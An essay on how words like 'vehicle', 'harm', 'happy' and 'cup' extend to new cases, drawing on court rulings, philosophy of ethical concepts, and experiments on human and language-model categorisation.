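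The game suggests why a large society might want judges to follow the text. People who disagree about what a rule is for can still give the same answer if they go by its words, but only if the words point to one answer. This gives people a reason to ignore the purpose of the park rule when someone brings a truck, but it helps much less when someone brings roller skates.

Kevin Tobia's "Testing Ordinary Meaning" (2020) examined dictionaries and large collections of everyday text, which judges use to find out what words mean. Tobia asked some people, including judges and law students, which things on a list were vehicles. Others had to decide from a dictionary definition or examples of usage in which an invented word replaced "vehicle". People given the definition included far more things than people given the examples, and neither group's answers reliably matched those of the people asked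 directly about vehicles.

A broad definition of "vehicle" covers almost anything that carries something, while most everyday sentences about vehicles concern cars and trucks. So if a collection of everyday sentences contains none that calls an aeroplane a vehicle, that shows only that people seldom call it one. Holmes's argument about the popular picture has a similar weakness, because a thing can belong to a category without resembling its typical members, as an ostrich is a bird despite being unlike a robin.

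### Asking a language model

Some American judges have begun consulting language models about the ordinary meaning of words. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a landscaper had installed a ground-level trampoline in a customer's garden, a child was injured, and the insurer refused to defend the landscaper, whose policy covered "landscaping". The appeal court decided the case on another ground, but Judge Kevin Newsom wrote separately that he had found dictionaries unhelpful and had asked ChatGPT whether installing such a trampoline was landscaping, and it answered yes. He suggested that models trained on huge amounts of ordinary writing might help judges find ordinary meaning, though he didn't propose letting the models decide cases.

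Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, Newsom asked three models ten times each what it means to "physically restrain" someone, a phrase that dictionaries don't define as a whole. The thirty answers differed in wording and detail but had a common core. He compared this variation to the way people answer such questions.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in "Not Ready for the Bench", asked language models whether legal language applied to particular facts and varied the format of the question. A model's conclusions could change greatly with the format, and its answers matched people's judgments only weakly or moderately. Jonathan Choi (2025), in "Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges", also found that answers depended heavily on the phrasing, the choice of model and how he turned the model's output into a verdict. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave leading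 models 500 hard questions drawn from real cases and found that the models sometimes changed sides when asked exactly the same question again.

Newer models have since replaced the ones used in these tests, and may give more consistent answers. Consistency would make the tool more useful, but it wouldn't solve Lord Leggatt's problem. If people use "newspaper" in two senses, the answers of a model that has learned their usage accurately should include both. Answers that always used the broad sense would obscure the choice the judges had to make.

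### Where courts differ from other speakers

A court's answer is binding because the court has authority, even if most judges think the answer is wrong. In the nurses' case, the first judge found the procedure lawful, all three judges in the Court of Appeal found it unlawful, and the House of Lords found it lawful by three to two. The procedure was therefore lawful, although five of the nine judges thought it was not. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the health department suspended its advice to nurses after the Court of Appeal's ruling, and the minister announced that the advice was back in force in the week of the Lords' decision. Neither the procedure nor anyone's use of the word "terminate" had changed between the two rulings. Ordinary speakers who disagree about surrogacy have no comparable authority to settle the question.

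Courts also have tie-breaking rules. Under the *rule of lenity*, American judges read a criminal statute in the defendant's favour if it remains seriously unclear after they have tried every other way of interpreting it. Holmes's point about fair warning is one of the usual justifications. A judge applies the rule when she can't find an answer, so acquitting someone under it doesn't mean she has discovered that the word didn't apply.

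A legislature can also change a statute if it dislikes the result. Congress added aircraft to the vehicle theft law in 1945. Parliament banned reproductive cloning within weeks of Quintavalle's victory in the High Court, and Britain extended the newspaper exemption to digital editions from May 2020. This possibility affects how judges reason. Lord Wilberforce could refuse to extend the Abortion Act partly because Parliament could reconsider it, whereas nobody can ask whoever introduced the word "mother" to reconsider how it applies.

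Courts usually write as though they were stating existing law, and they apply their rulings to past events. This is fair to nurses who took part in abortions before 1981 and needed to know whether they had committed a crime, but it isn't evidence that the answer existed before the ruling. If the Law Lords had decided *Quintavalle* the other way, lawyers would now say, just as correctly, that the 1990 definition excluded cloned embryos. Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the American Supreme Court in 1953 that "we are infallible only because we are final". When ordinary meaning, intention, purpose and the rest of the law leave two readings open, a final court's ruling may create the extension, even though the court presents it as existing law.

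Suppose a man kills a surviving Neanderthal, and a prosecutor charges him under a statute that defines murder as killing a "human being". The judge might acquit him because the statute was too unclear to give him fair warning. The next month she might hear a claim under a human rights statute, which courts tend to read generously, and rule that the Neanderthal's family are human beings. Each decision would be defensible, and the legislature might then amend the murder statute to cover Neanderthals too.

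## Whether "harm" and "wellbeing" extend differently from "cat" and "gold"

A judge who rules that a Neanderthal is a human being is partly deciding how people must treat him. A jeweller testing a yellow nugget makes no such decision, and once she has settled that chemical composition is what matters, a laboratory test can show whether the nugget is gold. But someone who asks whether a new drug harms its users may have every measurement of their bodies and moods and still have to work out which effects the users have reason to avoid.

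According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, applying a *thick* concept such as "cruel" seems to involve both evaluation and non-evaluative description. Applying a *thin* concept such as "good" or "ought" involves evaluation but little description. On many views, "harm" and "wellbeing" are thick. If evaluation helps determine what they cover, extending them may require a kind of judgment that extending "cat" doesn't.

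### Could an outsider learn "cruel"?

John McDowell argued in 1981 that evaluative concepts might extend to new cases differently from descriptive ones. Suppose an anthropologist who doesn't share a community's concern about cruelty lists the acts its members call cruel, describing each without evaluative words. McDowell claimed that however long her list grows, she may find no descriptive likeness that groups just these acts together. She would then have no way to tell which new acts count as cruel. Philosophers call concepts that lack such a likeness *shapeless*, and Väyrynen discusses McDowell's claim in *Shapelessness in Context*.

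Margaret Little's examples make this plausible. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap isn't being cruel. Simon Kirchin adds that one more fact can reverse a verdict. Refusing a young child chocolate might be cruel, but it might be kind if the chocolate would rot her teeth. If someone has also just hurt her feelings, it might be kinder to share the chocolate.

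Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000. They agree that verdicts change as we learn more facts. Breaking a promise may seem wrong, then right when we learn that it saved a life, then wrong again when we learn that it also caused many deaths. But people learn moral words from a finite number of examples and then apply them to new cases. As Tsu (2012) explains in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Jackson and his colleagues think the best explanation is that learners have recognized something the examples share. This shared feature could be a long disjunction. If some games share feature F1, others F2 and the rest F3, then all of them have the feature "F1 or F2 or F3".

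Tsu objects that nobody has produced a convincing pattern of this sort even for "game". If the pattern is too complicated to state, Jackson and his colleagues must explain how anyone learns it.

Their argument does make it likely that people who agree about new cases of cruelty are responding to something, but that something may include their own distress at the victim's pain. The anthropologist could learn to predict that distress, but she would then be studying the people who use the word as well as the acts they call cruel. A disjunction that fits every act so far also leaves open many candidate extensions to new acts.

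Väyrynen raises a different problem for McDowell's followers. Nobody can define "horse", "red" or "painful" in independent terms either, so someone who lacked one of these concepts might also be unable to extend it to new cases from a list of examples. Even if nobody can say what cruel acts have in common without using the word "cruel", the reason needn't be that "cruel" is evaluative. This seems right, and it means any special difficulty in extending "harm" must have another source.

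### Contested and interpretive concepts

"Harm" and "wellbeing" may differ from "cat" and "gold" in how people argue about them. In 1956 W. B. Gallie called some concepts *essentially contested*, including art, democracy and social justice. He illustrated the idea with an imaginary sport in which no league table decides who the champions are. Each team has its own style of play, and its supporters call it the champions because they think its style is the best way to play. They know other supporters disagree, and they keep trying to win them over.

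On Gallie's account, an essentially contested concept names a complex achievement that people value, but they disagree about which parts of it matter most. They trace their use of the concept back to an *exemplar*, an original achievement that all of them admire. This shared exemplar keeps them arguing about the same thing, though each can claim to continue it in a different direction. Gallie thought reasonable arguments could sustain these disputes without settling them.

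A dispute may have a correct answer even if it never ends. In Gallie's example, one group of supporters might be right about the best way to play. His account also fits "democracy" better than "harm", since harm isn't an achievement and people don't trace the word back to an admired original example.

Ronald Dworkin's later account is more optimistic. In *Law's Empire* (1986) he imagined a community whose members take off their hats to nobles only because the rules of courtesy require it. In time they come to think that courtesy has a point, such as showing respect, and that its rules should follow from that point. Someone may then argue that courtesy requires respect for people who do hard work rather than for people born to a title. Dworkin called courtesy an *interpretive* concept, meaning that its correct extension follows from the best justification of the practice of using it. He contrasted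 such concepts with natural-kind concepts, whose instances share a physical or biological nature.

Dworkin's contrast explains why laboratory tests can't settle what courtesy requires. But as in his view of hard legal cases, there is a single correct answer only if one justification is better than its rivals. Philosophers' attempts to define harm have quickly produced rival accounts.

### Three accounts of harm

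If one man punches another and breaks his nose, the victim is worse off than he was before and worse off than he would have been without the punch. Each comparison gives a candidate extension of "harm". On the *temporal* account, an event harms someone if it makes him worse off than he was. On the *counterfactual* account, it harms him if it leaves him worse off than he would otherwise have been.

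Simple cases favour the counterfactual account. If a thief steals half of a patient's medicine and she recovers more slowly, she is still getting better every day, but the thief has clearly harmed her. If a vaccine gives a child a sore arm and prevents a fatal disease, the child is briefly worse off than before, but few people would say the vaccine harmed him overall.

The counterfactual account does badly when one cause pre-empts another. Suppose Ann breaks Carl's arm, and that if she hadn't, Dave would have broken it in the same place a moment later. Carl is no worse off than he would have been, so the account implies that Ann didn't harm him. Its defenders can say that Ann and Dave harmed Carl together, but Dave never touched him. They can instead compare Carl's condition with what it would have been if nobody had attacked him, but then they need a reason to leave out Dave, who was about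 to attack.

Comparing a person's condition with what it was before, or with what it would otherwise have been, is difficult when the act being judged is creating that person. In a version of a problem that Derek Parfit made famous in 1984, a couple know that any child they conceive this month will have a painful disease but a life worth living. If they wait, they will have a different, healthy child. They don't wait, and they have a son with the disease. He had no earlier condition for the disease to worsen, and he would never have existed if they had waited, so it seems that nobody could have given him a better life.

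Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman, therefore hold that you harm someone if you cause them to be in a bad state, such as pain or disability, whatever the alternative was. This account implies that the couple harmed their son, and it also gives the expected answer about Ann. But it implies that the vaccination is a harm too, though one justified by its benefit. It may also imply that all parents harm their children, because every life contains some pain.

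| Case | Worse off than before? | Worse off than otherwise? | In a bad state as a result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punch that breaks a nose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft that slows a recovery | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vaccine that causes a sore arm | Yes, briefly | No | Yes |
| Ann breaks Carl's arm before Dave can | Yes | No | Yes |
| Child created with a painful disease | No | No | Yes |

Ben Bradley concluded in 2012 that no account of harm could satisfy everything philosophers want from the concept, and that moral philosophers should do without it. A less drastic response is to ask what depends on whether something counts as harm. If we are asking whether Ann should apologise and pay for the plaster cast, the bad state she caused seems to matter most. A doctor deciding whether to offer the vaccine should compare what will happen with and without it. In the case of the couple, people may disagree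 about whether the boy has any complaint against his parents, and that is a moral disagreement that more facts about the disease wouldn't resolve.

But the case of gold is somewhat similar, because chemists also had to decide whether isotopes mattered before they could classify a sample. They could choose by asking which classification explained more about how substances behave, whereas a choice between accounts of harm has to be judged against views about how people should treat one another.

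### Happiness in the machine

"Happiness" and "wellbeing" usually apply to the same lives, but Robert Nozick described a case that separates them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined an experience machine that could give someone any experiences she liked. While floating in a tank, she would believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just experience doing them. If he was right, wellbeing includes more than experience, though the woman in the tank might still be happy.

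Ordinary speakers seem to draw the same distinction. *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009), a blog post, describes a survey by the philosopher Dan Haybron about a man who thinks his life is going well when it is a catastrophe. Participants said he was happy but lacked wellbeing.

Refusing to plug in may also be weaker evidence about wellbeing than Nozick assumed. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. The share who chose to stay was 87% when he told them that they were really in a maximum-security prison, 46% when he told them nothing about their real lives, and 50% when he told them that they were really millionaire artists in Monaco. If people cared mainly about contact with reality, far more should have left, and many may instead prefer the life they are used to.

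A second new case involves direct stimulation of the brain, with no imaginary novel or friends. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a current into certain parts of their own brains. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart then imagined a man who spends his days stimulating his own brain for pleasure. Smart suggested that calling someone happy partly expresses a favourable attitude to his kind of contentment, and that people hesitate to call this man happy because they wouldn't want to be like him. On this view, two people could agree about everything the man feels and still disagree about whether he is happy. They could settle the disagreement only by agreeing about whether his way of life is good.

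Smart's suggestion has some experimental support. Psychologists usually define happiness as frequent good feelings, few bad ones and satisfaction with one's life. In *True Happiness* (2017), Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether people also consider how morally good someone's life is. In the first of their five studies, moral judgments affected whether academic researchers and untrained participants called someone happy. Further studies found evidence that the effect didn't come from bias due to dislike or from a belief that bad people always suffer. The effect also could not be due to participants thinking that the immoral characters felt worse.

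Critics reply that extreme wickedness may suggest a disordered mind, so participants may doubt that a cruel man is happy because they doubt that he is at peace with himself. A paper from the Cognitive Science Society supports the critics, reporting that Americans think happiness requires inner harmony but will call a bad person happy if he has found it.

If the critics are right, "happy" is mainly a psychological word, and the remaining question about Smart's man is whether someone absorbed in pleasure has any inner harmony. If Phillips and his colleagues are right, whether he is happy also depends on ethics. Either way, these results are about when people use the word. If morality influences their answers, that influence could be part of the concept or a common mistake in applying it, and we can't tell which without first having some account of what makes an application correct.

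### Why judgments widen

People can also extend a concept without noticing. In "Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment", David Levari and colleagues (2018) showed participants 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rare, these participants began to judge dots they had earlier called purple to be blue. This happened even when the researchers warned people about the effect and paid them to resist it.

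Levari and colleagues found the same with evaluative judgments. When threatening faces became rare, participants saw threats in faces they had previously thought harmless. When unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected proposals they would previously have approved. So if a society became kinder, its members might start to call milder acts cruel and conclude that cruelty was as common as ever.

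"Blue" widened in these experiments too, so they don't reveal anything special about evaluative concepts. But we should judge the two results differently. The participants had no reason to move the boundary of blue, and most would probably call the shift a mistake if someone showed it to them. A committee that has eliminated dangerous experiments may have good reason to judge the rest more strictly.

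In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychology's concepts of harm had been broadening for decades, a trend he called *concept creep*. His examples were abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. Some had spread to new kinds of case, as when "bullying" came to cover behaviour in offices as well as playgrounds. Others had spread to less severe cases, as when "trauma" came to cover events that were not life-threatening.

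Later tests by Haslam's group gave mixed results. In "The Semantic Inflation of 'Trauma' in Psychology", Naomi Baes and colleagues (2023) measured the emotional severity of the words that appeared near "trauma" in a large collection of psychology abstracts from 1970 onwards. The severity fell, as Haslam had predicted. But when Yu Xiao and colleagues (2023) applied a similar method to "anxiety" and "depression", the severity of the surrounding words rose, both in psychology and in general writing. Perhaps writers had come to treat these words more as names of illnesses.

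A broader concept of trauma might help people get treatment they need, or it might lead them to see themselves as damaged when they would have recovered anyway. Researchers can use word counts to detect that the concept has broadened, but not to settle whether people should accept the change.

### Moral Twin Earth

Some moral realists think that evaluative words work more like "gold" than these disputes suggest. Richard Boyd proposed in 1988 that "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of the word. Roughly, this means that causal connections with the property tend, over time, to make what people say with the word more nearly true of it. On this view, people could be wrong about goodness for centuries and later correct themselves, as they did about gold.

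Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied with Moral Twin Earth, a variation on Putnam's thought experiment about water. Väyrynen (2018) sets it out in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*. People on Earth and Moral Twin Earth both use "good" to evaluate actions and decide what to do. Let us suppose that their use follows whatever produces the most happiness on Earth, and whatever one could will as a universal law on Moral Twin Earth. Boyd's theory seems to imply that the word refers to different properties on the two planets. But if a visitor from Earth calls it good to kill one innocent person to save many, and her host denies it, they seem to be disagreeing, unlike an Earthling and a Twin Earthling who apply "water" to different liquids.

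Väyrynen defends Boyd by asking what would happen if people on both planets kept reasoning. If their views converged, the same property probably regulated both uses, and Boyd can say that they disagreed about that property. If their views never converged, even with methods free of bias and error, it would no longer be clear that they were talking about the same thing.

This is a good defence of Boyd's theory of reference, but it is less comforting about new cases. If the people on the two planets never converged, each group might apply its own word correctly. The visitor and her host would still have to decide whether to kill the innocent person, and learning that they had been using two concepts wouldn't help them decide.

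### Rival concepts of "ought"

The philosopher Matti Eklund generalizes this difficulty in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026). He imagines a community that uses the word "ought\*" to guide action exactly as we use "ought", but applies it to different acts. We know what we ought to do, and they know equally well what they ought\* to do. If we say that everyone ought to follow "ought", they can say that everyone ought\* to follow "ought\*". Any attempt to show that one concept is better uses another evaluative concept, which may also have a rival.

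A rival is worrying only if a whole community could seriously live by it, as the people of Moral Twin Earth do. "Ought+", which Eklund (2020) considers in *The Normative Pluriverse*, is not worrying in this way. It agrees with "ought" except that it never applies to helping someone cross the street on a Thursday. Like "grue", it has an exception that nobody has any reason to care about.

One reply is that rivals of this sort are impossible, because any word that guides action the way "ought" does must apply to the same acts. Eklund doubts that a word's role in guiding action could determine which acts it applies to. Even if it did, another community might live by a system of concepts that has no exact counterpart of "ought", and people could still wonder which system to use.

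Eklund's main target is what he calls the *ardent realist*, who believes that reality itself favours some actions. A more modest realist can accept that there are facts about what we ought to do and other facts about what we ought\* to do. For her, choosing which to follow may be a decision rather than a discovery. The argument also limits one natural way to settle a dispute about harm, which is to ask which of the three accounts we ought to use in medicine or law. This often works, but only where the question of what we ought to do has a definite answer.

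### Realists, constructivists and expressivists

The realist's best argument is that whole communities can be wrong. Slaveholders had a settled practice and could give reasons for it, but a realist can say without qualification that slavery harmed the people they enslaved, even if no amount of reflection would have made the slaveholders admit it. But she doesn't have to say that every moral question has one answer. Väyrynen notes Boyd's suggestion that "good" might partly denote two incompatible versions of the good, each a way for human beings to flourish.

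*Constructivists* hold that moral truths follow from the standpoint people take when reasoning about what to do. Sharon Street gave a strong argument for this in 2006. Evolution has shaped people's values, for example by making parents care for their children, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if this had led people to moral truths that held independently of what anyone valued. There is no such coincidence if moral truths depend on people's own values. Kantian constructivists think all rational agents must accept some common principles, so they can expect definite answers to many new questions. Street thinks the answers depend on what each person starts out valuing, so where two people's values differ, there may be no answer that is correct for both.

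Armstrong takes a similar position in the AXRP interview. He says that how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth is undefined for people who haven't worked it out. But most of the answers they might give rule out both a world without art and a world without people. Values can therefore exclude many outcomes without setting an exact exchange rate.

*Expressivists* hold that moral judgments express attitudes or plans rather than describing the world. This easily explains why the visitor and her host disagree, since one is for the killing and the other is against it. It also explains why someone can understand the word "harm" perfectly and still apply it badly. In a remark that Väyrynen quotes, Simon Blackburn wrote that "bad people moralize badly, but need not be confused". Many expressivists still call moral claims true. For them, saying there is no fact about whether the couple harmed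 their son is itself taking a moral position, perhaps that neither blaming nor excusing the parents would be a mistake. This is a good reason not to try to settle the matter by studying language alone. But Eklund argues that expressivism doesn't especially help with the problem of rival concepts, since expressing approval with "ought" doesn't show that reality favours it over "ought\*".

All three views therefore allow indeterminacy, but none requires it in every case. They differ more about what makes an answer correct than about how many questions have a correct answer.

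### From "all men are created equal" to votes for women

Armstrong's favourite example of a successful extrapolation can be told as a discovery. The American Declaration of Independence said in 1776 that "all men are created equal" and that governments get their just powers from the consent of the governed. Women were governed too, and many of the reasons people gave for denying them the vote were false, such as that they couldn't understand public affairs. In 1848 the women's rights convention at Seneca Falls changed the wording to "all men and women are created equal". On this telling, the convention applied a principle that Americans already accepted and corrected a mistake about whom it covered.

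The history of legal equality can also be told as a construction. The signers didn't intend women to vote, and most states then denied the vote to many men without property. In 1875 the Supreme Court unanimously held that women were citizens but that citizenship didn't include a right to vote. Women throughout the country gained that right only through a constitutional amendment in 1920. Opponents of women's suffrage extended the idea of equality differently, treating the household as the political unit and the husband as its voter. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong calls legal equality "a construction, a generalization, an extrapolation". He denies that people merely reassembled a finished concept that already existed.

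Each account is right about part of the history. People could discover that women were as capable as men of judging a government, and once they had, it was hard to defend the principle of consent while excluding women from voting. The husband's vote didn't solve this, because it didn't express his wife's consent when she disagreed with him. But no fact about equality required the remedy to be one vote for each adult, rather than some other arrangement that gave women as much power as men. A realist can hold that the injustice existed before anyone recognised it and still accept that people had to invent much of what replaced it.

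## How far people agree about new cases

Nearly all Americans now think that legal equality requires votes for women, but many may think so because they grew up with a decision that earlier generations made. Agreement about a case that nobody has met or discussed before is more informative, because people can't have learned the answer from one another.

If people independently give the same verdict on a new case, something they share is probably guiding them, which could be a rule they learned, a real likeness they notice, or a bias. A hundred people who always forget to carry would all say that 19 + 19 is 28. If people know all the relevant facts, have thought carefully and still disagree, that counts against a single extension in common use, though an epistemicist can still hold that one side is wrong.

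### Cups, strokes and sponges

In 1973 the linguist William Labov published an experiment in which people named drawings of cup-like containers, some much wider than others for their height. People called the narrow ones cups, and more people said "bowl" as the containers got wider, but they did not all switch at the same width. The contents also mattered. *Sémantique distributionnelle*, a Université Sorbonne Nouvelle course handout that reproduces his diagrams, summarizes one result as "If there is food in it, it's a bowl".

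Labov's containers are borderline cases along a familiar scale, so they show vagueness rather than open texture. In *Cups and glasses*, Andersen later studied when children learn that such boundaries are vague. If children have to learn this to know the word, two adults who disagree about whether a wide container is a cup may both fully understand the word.

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, tested categories that don't depend on one scale. Thirty students judged 540 pairs, such as whether an apple is a fruit, and judged them all again a month later. Another 24 students rated how typical each thing was of its category. The thirty agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that chairs are furniture and cucumbers aren't. They were much less consistent about things rated in between, such as bookends. Sixteen said that a stroke is a disease and fourteen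 that it isn't, and a month later eleven of the thirty had changed their minds.

The students split sixteen to fourteen on strokes, so two picked at random would disagree 51% of the time, but a student disagreed with her own earlier answer only 37% of the time. If everyone had been guessing, both figures would have been about 50%. So the students seem to have had views of their own about strokes, though not very firm ones.

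McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries. Their results fit that conclusion, but an epistemicist would also expect people to waver near a boundary that nobody can find. Hampton's *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* reanalysed the results and found that the more typical a thing seemed, the more likely people were to include it in the category. Some items departed from this pattern, partly because unfamiliarity had affected their typicality ratings. Someone who barely knows what a thing is may rate it as untypical for that reason alone.

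Borderline members are common. *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, describes research by Hampton in which people narrowly included sinks as kitchen utensils and narrowly excluded sponges. They also narrowly excluded tomatoes as vegetables, although the US Supreme Court had ruled in 1893 that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, based on the ordinary meaning of the word.

### The same containers in three languages

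In 1999 Barbara Malt and her colleagues compared how speakers of American English, Mandarin Chinese and Argentinian Spanish named sixty everyday containers. Grouped by their most frequent names, the containers fell into seven categories in English, fifteen in Spanish and five in Chinese. The largest Chinese category had forty containers, while the largest English one, "jar", had nineteen. Yet the three groups of speakers sorted the containers by similarity in much the same way.

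The experiment is evidence that likeness alone does not fix a word's extension. The three groups largely agreed about which containers were alike but drew the boundaries of their words in different places. This does not mean the Chinese speakers were wrong about which things are jars, since they were using a different word. If a manufacturer invented a new container, agreement about what it most resembled might not settle what to call it in any of the three languages.

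### How many concepts of a finch?

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, looked for differences among people who use the same word. They recruited 1,799 people online and asked each of them about one animal or one American politician. Someone asked about finches answered 36 questions, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, and then answered them all again. On average, people repeated their own answers 88% of the time.

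The researchers then grouped people whose answers were alike, using a statistical model that adds a group only if it improves predictions of the answers enough, allowing for people's inconsistency. With about a hundred people per word, this produced 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician.

To estimate how many more groups a larger sample would reveal, they borrowed a method from ecology. A biologist who has caught many species only once has probably missed others. If S is the number of groups found, f₁ the number with exactly one member and f₂ the number with exactly two, a simple estimate of the total is:

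S + f₁² / (2f₂)

For example, if there are ten groups, including four with one member and two with two members, the estimate is 10 + 16/4 = 14. Marti and colleagues used a refined version of this formula and concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning.

In another experiment, 1,000 people said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to two animals or two politicians. The researchers found similar numbers of groups. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but disagreed about whether they are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that some of this disagreement may be about what "graceful" means.

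These variants can have the same extension. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still apply "finch" to exactly the same birds. This is especially clear with the politicians, since people with very different ideas of Hillary Clinton all use her name for the same woman. The differences might affect how people extend "finch" to an unfamiliar bird, but the experiments didn't test that.

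One of the paper's figures is also hard to interpret. Agreement between different people averaged 50% and was as low as 33% for some words. This can't simply be the chance that two people chosen at random give the same answer. If a share p of people choose one of two options, that chance is p² + (1 − p)², which is at least one half. The groups are better evidence than this figure that people's ideas of these animals and politicians differ.

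The most important result for new cases is that people were poor at judging how many others agreed with them. After each answer, participants guessed how many people out of a hundred would agree. They usually guessed about two-thirds, almost regardless of the true figure. Even people whose answer hardly anyone shared tended to think they were in the majority. So a speaker's confidence that others would apply a word as she does is poor evidence that they would.

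Such differences can easily go unnoticed, because two people may talk about finches for years without either mentioning whales. *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate even when their concepts differ.

### Which boat is Drifter?

The ship of Theseus is further from everyday experience. In the ancient puzzle, the Athenians replace the ship's planks one by one until none of the original planks is left. Thomas Hobbes added a man who keeps the old planks and reassembles them, so that either ship could be considered the original. With ordinary boats, people rarely have to choose between continuity of form and continuity of material.

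For *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle* (2020), Rose, Machery and colleagues gave 2,722 people in twenty-two places a modern version of the puzzle. John built a rowboat called Drifter thirty years ago and has since replaced every plank. He then builds a second boat from the old planks, following the old plans. He has promised to lend Drifter to two friends, but they disagree about which boat it is. Participants said which friend they agreed with and how certain they were.

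Of the 2,426 people who answered a comprehension question correctly, 64% thought the repaired boat was Drifter, rather than the boat made from the old planks. In Italy 82% thought so, and in Mongolia 50% did. Among the Nasa, an indigenous people of Colombia, 71% chose the boat made from the old planks. People on both sides were confident, with an average certainty of about 79 out of 100.

Many participants also took a three-question test of reflectiveness, in which each question had a tempting wrong answer. Of those who got none right, 76% chose the repaired boat, compared with 58% of those who got all three right. This is some evidence against the view that careful reflection brings people to the same verdict. It isn't decisive, because the test compares more and less reflective people and doesn't show what happens when one person thinks about Drifter for longer.

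Rose and colleagues concluded that the Ship of Theseus story is a genuine puzzle because it pulls people in two directions. Campdelacreu and colleagues (2020), in *How to Test the Ship of Theseus*, replied that the results are not evidence of such a pull. As Dranseika explains in *Two Ships of Theseus*, their objection is that the data show sharp disagreement between people but do not show that any one person is conflicted or undecided.

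The objection seems right, and it leaves two explanations open. Perhaps some people have a settled concept on which a boat's form matters most, while others have one on which its material does. Or perhaps everyone's concept leaves the case open, and participants picked a boat because the experimenters offered only two answers. The participants' high certainty fits the first explanation better, but people can become confident of an answer they have just made up. Either way, the results are evidence against a single extension of "the same boat" that everyone already uses.

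Joshua Knobe has argued that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly similar across demographic groups, even in studies that find statistically significant differences. This is partly true of the Drifter case, since most groups favoured the repaired boat. But nearly all the groups were also divided, with a sizeable minority disagreeing with the local majority.

### How large groups come to agree

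People who begin with different labels can come to agree by using them to communicate. Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021), in *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, studied this with 1,500 unfamiliar shapes, each slightly different from the last, with no natural breaks between them. In each round of an online game, two players saw the same three shapes, and one typed a label of up to six characters to tell the other which shape to pick. Each player earned ten cents for a correct choice and lost one cent for a wrong one.

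The 1,480 players were all Americans whose first language was English. Some played in pairs, and others in groups of 6, 8, 24 or 50 whose members kept changing partners. Altogether they came up with nearly 5,000 labels. Different pairs had only 6% of their labels in common, while different groups of 50 had 50% in common and also divided up the shapes in much the same way.

This is surprising, because a larger group begins with more labels to choose from. Guilbeault and colleagues attribute it to a tipping point, where a label tends to spread to the rest of a group once about a quarter of its members have introduced it independently.

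As an example with invented numbers, suppose each player has a 40% chance of thinking of "crab" for a certain shape and a 5% chance of thinking of a particular rare label.

| Group size | Players needed to reach a quarter | Chance that "crab" gets there | Chance that the rare label gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 64% | 10% |
| 50 | 13 | 99% | Less than one in a million |

There are many rare labels, so a pair of people often settles on one of them, and different pairs settle on different labels. In a group of 50, only the common labels have a realistic chance of being adopted, and these are much the same in every group.

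"Crab" was popular in the real experiment too, but how well it suited the shapes doesn't fully explain why it won. In six further groups of 24, the researchers trained 37% of the players to use the rare label "sumo" for shapes that others usually called "crab", and "sumo" won in all six groups.

These groups created an extension more than they discovered one, since the shapes had no boundaries for the labels to match and a minority of planted players could change the outcome. But the players started with some shared associations. "Crab" was common at the beginning because many Americans independently thought of a crab, and players from another culture might have thought of something else.

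The experiment also weakens the argument from agreement. Fifteen groups of 50 players, with no contact between groups, reached similar vocabularies even though there was no correct answer to discover. Separate societies may likewise extend a concept in the same way because they began with the same associations. But the players had money to gain from being understood and no reason to care which label their group adopted. People who argue about who has human rights often care very much, so they may be slower to adopt the majority's usage.

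Sharing a word can bring people's ideas closer together even without conversation. *Mind Melds* reports experiments in which some participants heard one of two nonsense names with each shape, while others saw the same shapes without names. Those who heard the names later sorted the shapes more similarly to one another. This happened both with unfamiliar shapes and with categories based on a circle and a square, which people already have words for. So some of the agreement that seems to show a word has a settled extension may come from sharing the word.

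### Do language models reproduce the disagreement?

A language model that always classifies a stroke as a disease matches the majority of McCloskey and Glucksberg's thirty students, but not the fourteen who said it isn't one. A model that did so 53% of the time would match the overall split, but it would still simulate the students poorly, because each student tended to give the same answer when asked again. A good simulation would have to reproduce both the differences between students and the smaller differences between one student's answers.

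Most comparisons so far concern typical human judgments. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) tests models against the 1978 data and two other classic collections. The models formed broad categories similar to people's but captured finer differences in typicality less well. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), a study of Italian, notes that earlier research found only a moderate correlation between people's and models' typicality judgments. In its own test, models had to pick the more typical of two examples, and they did better when people strongly favoured one.

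Colours show a similar pattern. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on pictures and text name typical colours much as people do, but differ significantly from people on less typical ones. The models also gave the same colour different names on different objects. This is a little like the way Labov's participants took account of what was in the cup.

Researchers tested how much answers vary by using ten open-source models to simulate populations. They gave a model different prompts or made its output more random, so that each version could stand for a different person, and then collected colour associations and similarity judgments. No model was as diverse as real people, and models further trained on human or AI preferences were generally less diverse than those without that training.

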